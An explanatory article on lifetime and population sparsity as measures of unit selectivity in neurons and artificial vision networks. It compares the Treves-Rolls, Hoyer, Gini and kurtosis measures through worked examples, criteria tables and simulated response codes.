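# Lifetime and population sparsity as measures of unit selectivity in artificial vision networks

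## Two ways to read a table of responses

In the study of vision, sparsity measures how uneven a set of responses is. In a sparse code, most responses are weak or absent and a few are strong. Neuroscientists first applied the idea to neurons, and researchers now compute the same scores for artificial vision networks, where a unit is one element of the network whose activation (numerical output) they record. Lifetime sparsity measures how uneven one unit's responses are across many images. Population sparsity measures how uneven the responses to one image are across many units. Both use the same formulas and are often just called "sparsity", but a network can score high on one and low on the other.

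Both start from the response matrix, a table with one row per image and one column per unit. Here is an invented one.

| Image | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Teapot | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Beach | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |

Reading down the column for unit A shows a strong response to the dog, a faint one to the beach, and none to the other two images, so A has high lifetime sparsity. Unit B's responses were all 3 or 4, so its lifetime sparsity is low. The word "lifetime" comes from physiology, where the set of images stands in for the things a neuron is exposed to over its life. Some papers call the same quantity single-neuron selectivity.

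Reading across a row shows the population sparsity for that image. The teapot row is as sparse as possible because it has only one response, yet that response comes from B, the least selective unit in the table. The beach row has low population sparsity because all four units respond, three of them substantially. Its two largest responses come from C and D, which respond to almost nothing else. Selective units produce sparse rows only if they are selective for different images.

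Both scores depend only on the numbers in the column or row, not on what the images show. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* describes sparseness as "a function of the probability distribution of neural responses". If A had responded with 9 to the teapot and 0 to the dog, instead of the reverse, its lifetime score would be the same. A high score therefore cannot establish that A is a dog detector. With a thousand images, the score would be just as high if the ten that activated A had nothing visible in common.

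The same method shows that the values in each column determine little about the rows. If C's 8 moves from the beach to the teapot, and D's 7 and 1 are swapped so that the 7 falls on the bicycle, every column still holds the same four numbers, so no lifetime score changes. But the beach row changes from 1, 4, 8, 7 to 1, 4, 0, 1, and the teapot now has two responses instead of one.

### Why neuroscientists wanted the number

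Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, asked what sensory relays are for. A relay is any station where one set of nerve fibres passes signals to the next. The paper mostly develops the idea that relays strip out redundancy. In Barlow's simplified nervous system, a fibre either carries an impulse in a given time interval or does not, and a relay can adjust only the average number of impulses it sends on. Barlow proposed that the relay "economizes impulses" by using the available code that needs the fewest on average. Common inputs get outputs with few impulses, and rare inputs get outputs with many, sometimes more than the input had. Because the saving is only an average, even an ideal code of this kind would give some images rows with many impulses.

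He then took the idea to its limit, suggesting in a passage he labelled as speculation for entertainment only that a very few cells, or even one, might represent everything an animal senses at a given instant. He pointed out that a skilled writer can evoke a complicated scene with about four words a second from a vocabulary of about ten thousand. If the brain had a vocabulary of a million cells and used one impulse every tenth of a second, each cell would need to fire only about once a day.

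That calculation includes both kinds of sparsity. Hardly any of the million cells are active at one instant (a row of the table), and any one cell is active only about once a day (a column). Barlow could calculate one from the other by division because he was working with averages, with ten impulses a second spread over a million cells. Those averages don't show whether some cells fire more often than others.

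Memory theorists cared about sparsity for a different reason, which is that it reduces interference between stored patterns. Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, considered networks that store associations between pairs of activity patterns. In the simplest case, a Hebb rule strengthens the connection between each active input and each active output cell. When one stored input pattern returns, every other stored pattern that shares active inputs with it adds some of its own output as noise. Patterns with negative entries could overlap and still cancel out, but firing rates cannot be negative, so two patterns avoid interfering only if they share no active inputs. Ten patterns fit without overlap if each uses a tenth of the inputs, and a hundred fit if each uses a hundredth.

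Rolls and Treves argued that a code can be too sparse. With one cell per memory, a network can no longer complete a partial or noisy pattern, or keep working after losing a few cells. The advantage of sparseness also depends on the learning rule. In networks of linear neurons, it disappears if the rule measures each input's firing relative to that input's own average. With nonlinear neurons, they found an advantage under all the rules they considered. In *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, Treves and Rolls (1991) then studied networks that recall a whole pattern from a fragment of it, with neurons whose firing rates vary continuously. Sparseness was again the parameter that most affected how many patterns a network could retrieve.

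Natural images gave researchers another reason to study sparsity. In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, Field (1994) argued that codes resembling wavelet transforms, which describe an image through small localized patterns at several scales, suit natural scenes because these codes produce sparse response histograms. By sparse he meant high in kurtosis, a statistic that is large when most values lie near the average and a few lie far from it. According to Homann, Kim and colleagues in *Passive Exposure Sparsifies Neural Activity in the Primary Visual Cortex*, Olshausen and Field extended this work in 1996 by showing that a sparse code that represents natural images with low error uses Gabor-like receptive fields. These are small striped patches of light and dark, like those physiologists find in the primary visual cortex (V1). Sparsity scores thus became relevant to explaining V1's receptive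 fields, as well as to savings in energy or memory. Homann and colleagues also list easier readout by later circuits and faster learning among the supposed benefits of sparse codes, but they caution that an overly sparse code represents very little.

### One word for two things

These motives do not all require the same measurement. The memory argument is about overlap between patterns, and each pattern is a row of the table. Field's argument was about histograms of responses to natural scenes, which a physiologist recording from one cell would build from a column.

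Rolls and Treves noted the difference but spent only a few lines on it. They defined a sparse representation as one in which a given stimulus activates only a small fraction of the neurons. They used "fine tuning", a term from single-cell recording, to mean that a given neuron responds to only a small proportion of the stimuli. They then treated the two as equivalent, provided that the stimuli, taken together, activate neurons distributed evenly over the network. The equivalence depends on this condition, which is easy to overlook. The invented table above does not meet it, since unit B responds to every image and unit C to only one.

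A modeller can assume this condition, but an experimenter would have to check it. In their mathematical model, Treves and Rolls drew the firing rate of every cell in every pattern independently from one distribution. A column and a row of the table are then two samples from that distribution, so one number can describe both.

Rolls and Tovee (1995) soon applied this measure from memory theory to laboratory recordings. In *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, they recorded single neurons in macaques that were looking at 68 images, 23 of faces and 45 of other scenes. They computed sparseness for each neuron over the images, so each value summarized one column of the table. They counted it as an advantage that theorists already used the same measure to calculate storage capacity, but this holds only if the recorded neurons also have the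 even spread that the theory assumes.

An experimenter who records one neuron at a time fills in the response matrix column by column. Scoring a row properly requires the responses of many neurons to the same image, sampled without bias towards the active ones. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports that earlier studies therefore inferred population sparseness from lifetime measurements.

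In *Characterizing the sparseness of neural codes*, Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) pointed out that researchers were using "sparse" for two different properties of a code. They called it population sparseness when few neurons are active at any time, and lifetime sparseness when each neuron's lifetime response distribution has high kurtosis. They wrote that the two properties are related but not identical, and the two did not correlate in the simulated codes they tested.

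Papers now often define the two scores together. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses one equation from the physiologists Vinje and Gallant for both, with the index counting stimuli for the lifetime score and units for the population score. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* does the same for the units of a model of MT, a motion-sensitive area of the brain, and averages the population scores over all stimuli and the lifetime scores over all units. Averaging is convenient, but it hides differences between individual stimuli and between individual units. In the invented table, it would combine the teapot row's score with the beach row's, and unit A's score with unit B's.

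### What counts as a unit in an artificial network

There is little doubt about what a column of the table stands for when the data come from neurons, but for an artificial network the researcher has to decide, and the decision can change the score.

A convolutional network processes an image by sliding small filters over it. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, and its outputs form a grid called a channel. A layer with 256 channels on a 14-by-14 grid has 196 positions per channel, so it produces 50,176 numbers for each image. A unit can be any one of these numbers, which is the output of one channel at one position. Alternatively, a unit can be a whole channel, pooled over its positions by taking the average or the maximum, which leaves 256 units.

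A channel whose filter responds to vertical edges can have high or low lifetime sparsity on the same photographs, depending on whether its responses are read at one position or as the maximum over all positions. At any single position, most photographs have no vertical edge, so the column would be mostly zeros with a few large values. Nearly every photograph has a vertical edge somewhere, so the column of maximum values would be close to flat. The choice also affects rows. If every position counts as a unit, a picture of a small bird against an empty sky can have a sparse row simply because most positions contain only sky.

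A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, for instance 196 of them, and turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. Most versions also add a class token, which belongs to no patch and which the network uses to produce its final answer. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between the tokens, and then a small network with a wider hidden layer processes each token separately. A hidden dimension is one entry in a token's list of numbers, at whichever stage the researcher records.

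A unit in a transformer can therefore be a hidden dimension at one token, the same dimension pooled over all tokens, or the same dimension at the class token. Dimensions correspond roughly to channels and tokens to positions, so pooling over tokens brings back the vertical-edge problem. The correspondence is only rough because a token can carry information from anywhere in the image after a few rounds of attention, and the class token has no counterpart in the grid of a convolutional layer.

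The activation function, the rule a network applies to each weighted sum before passing it on, also affects the table. Many convolutional networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Mudrik and Pitkow's teaching notebook, *Sparsity and Sparse Coding*, implements it as a threshold that subtracts a fixed amount from the input and replaces any negative result with zero. The fixed amount is usually zero, so ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting table resembles a table of firing rates, with no negative entries and often many exact zeros.

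Vision transformers mostly use the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), a smooth function, in the hidden layer of that small network. GELU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns strongly negative ones into values very near zero, but mildly negative inputs give small negative outputs, down to about −0.17. Exact zeros are rare in such a table, so counting inactive units requires a cutoff. The token lists that run between layers are not direct outputs of an activation function, and large negative values are common in them. Before computing any score, the researcher must decide whether a strongly negative entry counts as a strong response or as no response.

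## What the four measures compute and where they disagree

Each of the four measures turns one column or row of the response matrix, with n entries r₁ to rₙ, into a single number. The formulas are easiest to follow for firing rates or ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so negative entries are discussed after the formulas. Unit A's column from the invented table, (9, 0, 0, 1), serves as a test case.

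### The formulas

The Treves-Rolls measure starts from the activity fraction, a, which is the squared mean response divided by the mean squared response:

a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

Unit A's mean response is 2.5, and the square of that is 6.25. Its squared responses are 81, 0, 0 and 1, which average 20.5, so a is 0.30. The value of a is 1 for a unit that responds equally to every image and 1/n for a unit that responds to only one. For a unit that is either silent or active at one fixed level, a equals the fraction of images that activate it. In *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, a statistical study of cells in the human medial temporal lobe, Magyar and Collins (2014) point out that no other combination of the mean and the mean square has this property.

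Low values of a mean sparse, and Rolls and Tovee reported their results in that direction. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, give the version due to Vinje and Gallant, which reverses the direction and stretches the range so that a single non-zero response scores exactly 1:

S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

Unit A has an S of 0.93. Both versions are called Treves-Rolls, so readers of a paper have to check whether a higher value means more or less sparse. For instance, the average of 0.34 that Magyar and Collins quote for cells in the macaque hippocampus is an activity fraction, and it corresponds to an S of about 0.66. From here on, a higher score always means sparser.

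The Hoyer ratio uses L1, the sum of the absolute responses, and L2, the square root of the sum of the squared responses (their Euclidean length).

H = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

If only one entry is non-zero, L1 equals L2 and H is 1. If all the entries are equal, L1/L2 takes its largest value, √n, and H is 0. Unit A's responses have an L1 of 10 and an L2 of 9.06, so its H is 0.90.

Hoyer introduced this ratio in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, for a method that splits a table of data into a set of building blocks and a list of how much of each block every data point contains. He wanted to fix the sparseness of either part in advance, so he faced a version of the row-and-column question. In his example, a doctor assumes that most diseases are rare but that one disease can cause many symptoms. The list of patients with a given disease is then sparse, while the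 list of its symptoms need not be. Hoyer concluded that there is no general answer and that the experimenter has to choose which list to make sparse.

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. With the responses sorted so that r₍₁₎ is the smallest and r₍ₙ₎ the largest, the formula is

G = 1 − 2 × Σ (r₍ₖ₎ / L1) × (n − k + ½) / n

where the sum runs over k from 1 to n. The last factor is a weight, close to 1 for the smallest response and close to 0 for the largest. The same number comes out of a calculation that is easier to picture: draw two entries at random (possibly the same one twice), take the average absolute difference between them, and divide by twice the mean. For unit A the average difference is 3.5 and twice the mean is 5, so G is 0.70. The highest possible value is 1 − 1/n, which for four images is 0.75.

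Excess kurtosis works with deviations from the mean instead of the responses themselves:

K = mean of (r − mean)⁴ / [mean of (r − mean)²]² − 3

Raising deviations to the fourth power gives the few largest ones most of the weight. Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a normal distribution 0. Lehky and colleagues interpret high kurtosis to mean that more of the variance comes from infrequent large events rather than frequent small ones.

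Unit A is highly selective, but its excess kurtosis is only −0.70 because the image set is so small. With n responses, K cannot exceed roughly n − 5, and with four the exact maximum is −0.67. Even the teapot row, which has a single nonzero response, scores below a normal distribution. With a thousand images the maximum is 995, so a kurtosis value means little unless the number of responses is also reported.

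Lehky and colleagues also tried a contrast index, the difference between the largest and smallest response divided by their sum. They found it useless because it was close to 1 for every neuron and every image. A single zero in the list of responses is enough to make the index exactly 1.

### Hoyer and Treves-Rolls are one measure

For non-negative responses, L1 is n times the mean, and L2 squared is n times the mean square. Dividing one by the other gives

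(L1/L2)² = n² (mean of r)² / (n × mean of r²) = n × a

The activity fraction is therefore the squared L1/L2 ratio divided by n. Putting L1/L2 = √n × √a into Hoyer's formula gives

H = √n (1 − √a) / (√n − 1)

S and H depend only on n and a, and both fall as a rises, so they rank any set of response vectors with the same n in the same order. When a researcher reports that a ranking of units holds for both the Treves-Rolls and the Hoyer measure, the second measure adds no independent support.

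S and H are on different scales. For large n, S is close to 1 − a and H to 1 − √a, so an S of 0.50 corresponds to an H of 0.29, an S of 0.75 to 0.50, and an S of 0.99 to 0.90. A reader comparing a Hoyer value of 0.68 in one paper with a Treves-Rolls value of 0.90 in another might conclude that the second network was much sparser, when both values could describe the same unit.

Because the conversion between S and H is nonlinear, the two measures can also disagree about which layer is sparser when their values are averaged across units. Suppose that in one layer half the units are on for 10% of images and the other half for 90%, while in another layer every unit is on for 45%. Mean S is 0.50 in the mixed layer and 0.55 in the uniform one, but mean H is 0.37 in the mixed layer and 0.33 in the uniform one. The layers' order reverses even though S and H rank the individual units identically.

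The mean square is the squared mean plus the variance, so a equals 1 / (1 + CV²), where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. S and H therefore measure relative spread, and neither involves counting how many responses are zero.

### Six patterns of response

The table gives the four scores for six idealized units tested on a very large number of images. When a unit is "on", it gives one fixed response, and otherwise its response is zero. The exponential responses have a mean of 1, with many weak values and progressively fewer strong ones. The responses in the last row are normally distributed random numbers with a mean of zero, passed through a ReLU.

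| Responses | Treves-Rolls S | Hoyer | Gini | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On for 10% of images | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| On for 50% of images | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | −2.0 |
| On for 90% of images | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5.1 |
| Exponential | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| Exponential, plus a baseline of 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 6.0 |
| Gaussian noise through a ReLU | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 2.4 |

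For an on/off unit that is on for a fraction p of images, a equals p, and S and the Gini index both equal 1 − p. Excess kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, which stays the same if p and 1 − p are swapped. A unit that is on for one image in ten therefore has the same kurtosis as a unit that is off for one image in ten. Both have a small group of responses far from the mean, and raising deviations from the mean to the fourth power removes their sign.

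As an on/off unit becomes more selective, its kurtosis also falls and then rises. It drops from 5.1 to −2.0 as p falls from 90% to 50%, then climbs, passing 0, the value for a normal distribution, at about 21%. Ranking units by kurtosis would therefore put a unit that is on for 90% of images above one that is on for 20%. This may seldom cause problems in recordings from sparsely firing neurons, but some channels in an artificial network are active for nearly every image, and they can get high kurtosis scores because of the few images for which they are inactive.

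The exponential unit and the half-on unit have the same S, H and Gini index, even though the half-on unit is silent for half the images and the exponential unit is never completely silent. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses Hoyer's formula but describes it as arguably measuring skewness rather than sparsity. The objection has some merit, because a reader who takes "sparse" to mean "mostly zeros" will misread a middling score. But "skewness" is not quite accurate either, because Hoyer's ratio is 0.29 for both units, although the half-on unit's responses are symmetric around their mean and the exponential unit's are strongly skewed. The two units' kurtosis values differ by eight.

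S and the Gini index are close in most rows, but they can rank units differently. A unit that is on for 30% of images scores 0.70 on both, while the rectified noise in the last row scores 0.68 on S and 0.71 on Gini. The unit is therefore sparser than the noise by S but less sparse by Gini.

### Noise, baselines and negative responses

The noise row is a useful baseline for scores from trained networks. The ReLU sets half of the random numbers to zero. If the random numbers have a standard deviation of 1, the outputs have a mean of 0.40 and a mean square of 0.50, so a is 1/π, or 0.32. S is therefore 0.68, even though no images are involved.

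S falls to 0.39 if the mean of the random numbers before the ReLU is one standard deviation above zero, and rises to 0.91 if it is one standard deviation below. In a network, the bias (a constant added to a unit's weighted sum) shifts the ReLU's input in the same way. Two units could therefore compute the same weighted sum of the same inputs, yet one could look highly selective and the other broadly tuned only because their biases differ. A score of 0.7 or even 0.9 is informative only when compared with another score, such as the same layer's score before training.

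Adding a constant after the activation function has a different effect, changing S and the Gini index but not kurtosis. With a baseline of 1, the exponential unit's mean doubles from 1 to 2 while its standard deviation stays at 1, so S falls from 0.50 to 0.20. The Gini index halves because the differences between responses stay the same but are divided by a mean twice as large. Kurtosis stays at 6 because deviations from the mean don't change. Lehky and colleagues relied on this property when they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate from its responses, since the subtraction cannot change a single neuron's kurtosis.

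Kurtosis does not change when a constant is added to all of a unit's responses. Whether this is an advantage depends on what zero means in the data. After a ReLU, zero is the lowest possible output. A unit that never drops below 1 sends at least that much to the next layer for every image, so a lower score is appropriate. Where the zero point is arbitrary, a score that does not depend on it is safer. This invariance applies only to columns, which each hold one unit's responses. Units have different baselines, so subtracting them takes different amounts from the entries of a row and can change the row's kurtosis.

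Negative entries are harder to deal with, because three of the four measures assume that there are none. A unit without an activation function might produce normally distributed responses with a mean of zero. Their sample mean is then close to zero, so a is close to zero and S is close to 1. That score rates the unit as nearly as sparse as possible, although it gives a substantial response, positive or negative, to most images. S can even exceed 1, the top of its scale. The four responses 1, −1, 1, −1 have a mean of exactly zero, which gives an S of 1.33.

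Taking absolute values first lowers the Gaussian unit's S to 0.36, while passing the same responses through a ReLU gives the 0.68 shown in the table. The same responses can therefore score about 1, 0.68 or 0.36, depending on preprocessing that a methods section may not mention. Hoyer's formula includes the absolute values, so it gives the Gaussian unit 0.20 whether or not they are taken first, and its equivalence with Treves-Rolls fails if S is computed from raw signed data. The Gini index also requires absolute values for signed data, because it divides by the sum of the responses and can be any size when positive and negative responses nearly cancel. Only kurtosis can be applied to signed responses without preprocessing, and it gives the Gaussian unit 0.

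Taking absolute values also counts strongly negative entries as strong responses. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, where they pick out the largest entries in language models' hidden states by absolute value.

### Six criteria for a sparsity measure

The four measures can disagree, so it would help to have grounds for preferring one. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) set out six properties that a sparsity measure should have and checked fifteen common measures against them. Four of the properties go back to economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on income inequality, which explains their names. Robin Hood concerns moving an amount from a large entry to a smaller one without reversing their order, Rising Tide concerns adding the same amount to every entry, and Cloning concerns duplicating the whole list. Bill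 Gates concerns making one already large entry larger, and Babies concerns adding entries of zero.

| Criterion | Example | Sparsity should | Gini | Hoyer | Treves-Rolls S | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | 0, 1, 3, 5 becomes 0, 2, 3, 4 | fall | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Scaling | 0, 1, 3, 5 becomes 0, 2, 6, 10 | stay the same | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide | 1, 3, 5 becomes 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 | fall | yes | yes | yes | no |
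| Cloning | 0, 1, 3, 5 becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 | stay the same | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bill Gates | 0, 1, 3, 5 becomes 0, 1, 3, 20 | rise | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Babies | 0, 1, 3, 5 becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5 | rise | yes | yes | yes | no |

The verdicts on Gini and Hoyer are Hurley and Rickard's own. Treves-Rolls is not among their fifteen measures, but its verdicts follow from its equivalence to Hoyer at a fixed length and from the formula for S where the length changes. (A list with one non-zero entry is a small exception to Babies for both measures, since it already scores 1 and stays there.)

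The kurtosis column reports excess kurtosis, but the row labelled kurtosis in their paper reports κ₄, which is the sum of the fourth powers divided by the square of the sum of squares, without subtracting the mean. They found that κ₄ meets Scaling, Rising Tide and Bill Gates and fails the rest. Unlike κ₄, excess kurtosis passes Cloning and fails Rising Tide, so their table can't be cited for which criteria excess kurtosis meets.

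Excess kurtosis fails the Robin Hood criterion, which requires sparsity to fall when values are evened out. In Hurley and Rickard's example, changing 0, 1, 3, 5 to 0, 2, 3, 4 raises excess kurtosis from −1.43 to −1.15. It also fails the Babies criterion, which requires sparsity to rise when zeros are added. If a unit responds equally to nine of ten images, adding an eleventh image that doesn't activate it makes the unit more selective but lowers its excess kurtosis from 5.1 to 0.7.

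Hurley and Rickard also ran a small numerical test on lists of zeros and ones, varying the proportion of zeros. They noted that κ₄ barely changed until the lists were already quite sparse, then rose sharply. For such a list, κ₄ is one divided by the number of ones. In a list of a hundred entries, κ₄ is 0.01 with a hundred ones, only 0.1 with ten, and 1 with a single one.

Their table appears to be wrong in listing the ratio L2/L1, on which both S and H are based, as failing Rising Tide. Adding a constant does not change a list's length, and at a fixed length Hoyer is an increasing function of L2/L1, so the two must pass or fail together. Their proof that Hoyer passes is sound, so L2/L1 should pass too. In their example, where 1, 3, 5 becomes 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, the ratio falls from 0.66 to 0.64.

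The six criteria also overlap. Hurley and Rickard proved that any measure satisfying Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning guarantees Babies. A numerical example shows how the second proof works. Three copies of the list 1, 3 make 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, which has the same sparsity. Sharing the last copy's values between the other two in proportion gives 1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 0, 0. This raises sparsity, because each transfer is Robin Hood in reverse. Scaling everything by two thirds gives 1, 3, 1, 3, 0, 0, which is two copies of 1, 3, 0. The list with an extra zero is therefore sparser than the original. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) uses the same shortcut for a family of variability measures, proving four of the properties and inferring the other two from them.

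Because of the Babies property, adding images that leave a unit silent raises its lifetime sparsity even though the unit itself has not changed, so every lifetime score depends on the choice of test images. Dead units, which give zero to every image tested, raise the population sparsity of each row in the same way. Suppose the responses in a row are exponential, with an a of 0.50. Doubling the row's length with dead units halves a and raises S from 0.50 to 0.75, and it does the same for every other image. A dead unit's own column has no score, because each formula then divides zero by zero. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, remark that a list of zeros is sparse if one counts important entries and dense if one looks at how evenly the energy is distributed. A researcher has to exclude dead units or assign them a value by hand, and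 should report which.

Hurley and Rickard found that, of the fifteen measures they compared, only the Gini index meets all six criteria. Diao and colleagues, who wanted to judge how many weights they could remove from a network, later proved that a family of measures they call the PQ Index also meets all six. In its simplest form, which uses L1 and L2, the PQ Index equals 1 − √a, which is Hoyer's ratio without the rescaling that lets it reach 1. The measure 1 − a also meets all six, because it is an increasing function of 1 − √a that does not depend on the length of the list. Hoyer and Treves-Rolls fail Cloning only because they are corrected for n so that their scales run from 0 to 1.

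How much this loss matters depends on the comparison. Hurley and Rickard call Cloning arguable for some applications, and *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) dismisses it as not crucial. That is mostly right for lifetime scores, since a researcher normally shows every unit the same images and all columns have the same length. Population scores, however, are computed on rows, which differ in length from layer to layer. Cloning the list 0, 1, 3, 5 lowers its Hoyer score from 0.48 to 0.37 and its S from 0.56 to 0.48, while its Gini index stays at 0.47. The effect is smaller at realistic sizes. If a layer with 64 units and a layer with 2,048 have the same activity fraction, the narrow layer's Hoyer score is about 12% higher, while its S is less than 2% higher.

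The criteria give a reason to avoid kurtosis as a general measure of sparsity. They do not favor either Gini or Treves-Rolls when units are tested on the same images, because both measures then meet every applicable criterion. In that case, the two differ in how much weight they give to a few very strong responses.

### When weak responses dominate the score

Magyar and Collins raised this problem because two ways of measuring sparsity seemed to give incompatible results for the hippocampus. They define a cell's sparsity as the fraction of stimuli that raise its response above a threshold. In their best-fitting model of the human hippocampus, 93% of the cells respond to only about 0.1% of stimuli. The activity fraction of 0.34 from the macaque hippocampus suggests far broader responses. The species differ, but Magyar and Collins argued that the numbers could conflict even if the cells behaved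 alike, and they constructed a hypothetical cell to show how.

The cell responds strongly to a small fraction α of stimuli, its targets, with a mean response of r₁. To everything else it responds weakly but not at zero, with a mean of r₀ and a standard deviation of Δr₀. If α is small enough, the targets contribute almost nothing to either the mean or the mean square, and the activity fraction approaches

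a ≈ 1 / (1 + Δr₀²/r₀²)

Neither α nor r₁ appears in this expression, so the score measures how variable the background responses are and does not reflect the selective response that made the cell interesting.

In a numerical example, background responses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and one image in a thousand is a target that always gets the same strong response.

| Responses | Treves-Rolls S | Hoyer | Gini | Excess kurtosis |
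|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Background, with targets at 10 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Background, with targets at 50 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 495 |

The unit's response to a target is 10. The background reaches that level only about once in 22,000 images, so almost every response of 10 or more means that a target is present. Yet including the targets changes S by only 0.01, and a ranking by S would put this unit well below the rectified noise in the earlier table.

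The bottom row shows where the counterexample starts to fail. Magyar and Collins state that the background dominates when α is much smaller than r₀/r₁. By their formula for a, this holds only if α is much smaller than the square of r₀/r₁, a stricter condition, because the mean square contains the squared target response. With targets at 50, α is a twentieth of r₀/r₁ but 2.5 times its square, and S rises to 0.76. For a unit that responds strongly to one image in a thousand, the targets start to dominate the mean square when their responses are about 30 times the background. For one image in a hundred, the threshold is about 10 times.

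The four measures disagree sharply in that bottom row. The Gini index barely changes, because it depends on plain differences between responses and only one response in a thousand is unusual. S rises by half because it depends on squares, and kurtosis rises about eightyfold because it depends on fourth powers. A researcher looking for units with rare, very strong responses would find this unit with kurtosis but miss it with the Gini index, even though the Gini index meets all of Hurley and Rickard's criteria.

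The problem disappears if the background is exactly zero, because *a* is then again the fraction of images that activate the unit. A ReLU with a sufficiently negative bias makes the background zero, but pooling a channel by its maximum often leaves it nonzero, for the same reason that the vertical-edge channel responded to nearly every photograph.

As a remedy, Magyar and Collins recommend counting responses above a threshold, but only for cells that are quiet most of the time and occasionally far more active. They consider a threshold much less sensible for a cell that fires steadily at varying levels. The same holds for a channel whose activations tail off smoothly, with no gap between weak and strong. If those activations are exponential with a mean of 1, the channel counts as responsive to 14% of images at a threshold of 2 and to 2% at a threshold of 4.

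## Simulated codes: why lifetime and population scores separate

The codes below show how lifetime and population scores can differ. Each has four images and four units. The numbers beside an image are the responses of units A to D, and S is the rescaled Treves-Rolls score.

| Image | One image each | Four copies | One strong unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 1, 1, 1 |
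| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 1, 1, 1 |
| Lifetime S | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Population S | 1 | 0 for image 1, otherwise undefined | 0.79 |

In the first code, each unit responds to only one image, and no two units share an image. The table of responses is an identity matrix. Every row and column contains a single response, so the lifetime and population scores are both 1.

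The second code consists of four copies of one unit, which responds only to image 1. Each column still has a lifetime S of 1. The row for image 1 has four equal responses, so its population S is 0. The other three rows are blank and have no score. The average population S is 0 if the blank rows are left out, and 0.75 if each is counted as perfectly sparse because nothing responded.

In the third code, unit A always gives 10 and the others always give 1. No unit's response varies between images, so every lifetime score is 0. But the responses within each row are uneven, with a mean of 3.25 and a mean square of 25.75, so a is 0.41 and the population score S is 0.79. A high population score therefore does not guarantee that the responses carry any information about the image, since all four rows here are identical.

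### When the averages have to agree

The average lifetime score and the average population score must be equal in a code where every response is either zero or the same fixed value. Suppose a table of such responses has M images and N units, and let T be the number of non-zero responses in the table.

A unit that is on for k images has an activity fraction a of k/M. These fractions sum to T/M over all the units, so their average is T/(MN). An image that activates j units has an activity fraction of j/N. These fractions sum to T/N over all the images, so their average is also T/(MN). The average of 1 − a is therefore the same over columns and rows, and it equals the proportion of zeros in the table. Blank rows and columns have to be included, with a = 0.

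By this calculation, the first two codes in the table each average 0.75 for both lifetime and population sparsity. The gap between the second code's two scores came entirely from dropping the blank rows.

The proof applies to 1 − a but not to S, which divides 1 − a by 1 − 1/n. For a column, n is the number of images, and for a row it is the number of units. With 1,000 images and 16 units, an average 1 − a of 0.80 becomes a lifetime S of 0.80 and a population S of 0.85. A blank row with a = 0 would get an S above 1, the top of the scale. Some papers do not rescale. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity*, a study of mouse visual cortex, computes both scores with a version from Willmore and Tolhurst that takes absolute values and has a maximum of 1 − 1/n.

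Apart from rescaling and blanks, a gap between the two averages can come from units that respond at different strengths or from graded responses. As an example with graded responses alone, suppose two units both give 3 to one image and 1 to another. The average 1 − a is 0.20 over columns (units) and 0 over rows (images). Swapping the second unit's responses, so that it gives 1 to the first image and 3 to the second, raises the row average to 0.20 as well. In an on/off code, rearrangements like this cannot change the average.

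A more general rule follows from a different way of writing the scores. *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* defines both as the variance of the responses divided by their mean square, which is 1 − a, and then rescales. If each row and column counts in the average in proportion to its own mean square, the denominators cancel, and before rescaling

population score − lifetime score = (variance of unit means − variance of image means) / mean square of the whole table

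A unit mean is one unit's average response over all images, and an image mean is the average response of all units to one image. The rule holds for any table, including one with blanks, because blanks have zero weight. In the code with one strong unit, the unit means are 10, 1, 1 and 1, with a variance of 15.2, and the image means are all equal. The gap is 15.2/25.75, or 0.59, which equals 1 − a for that row.

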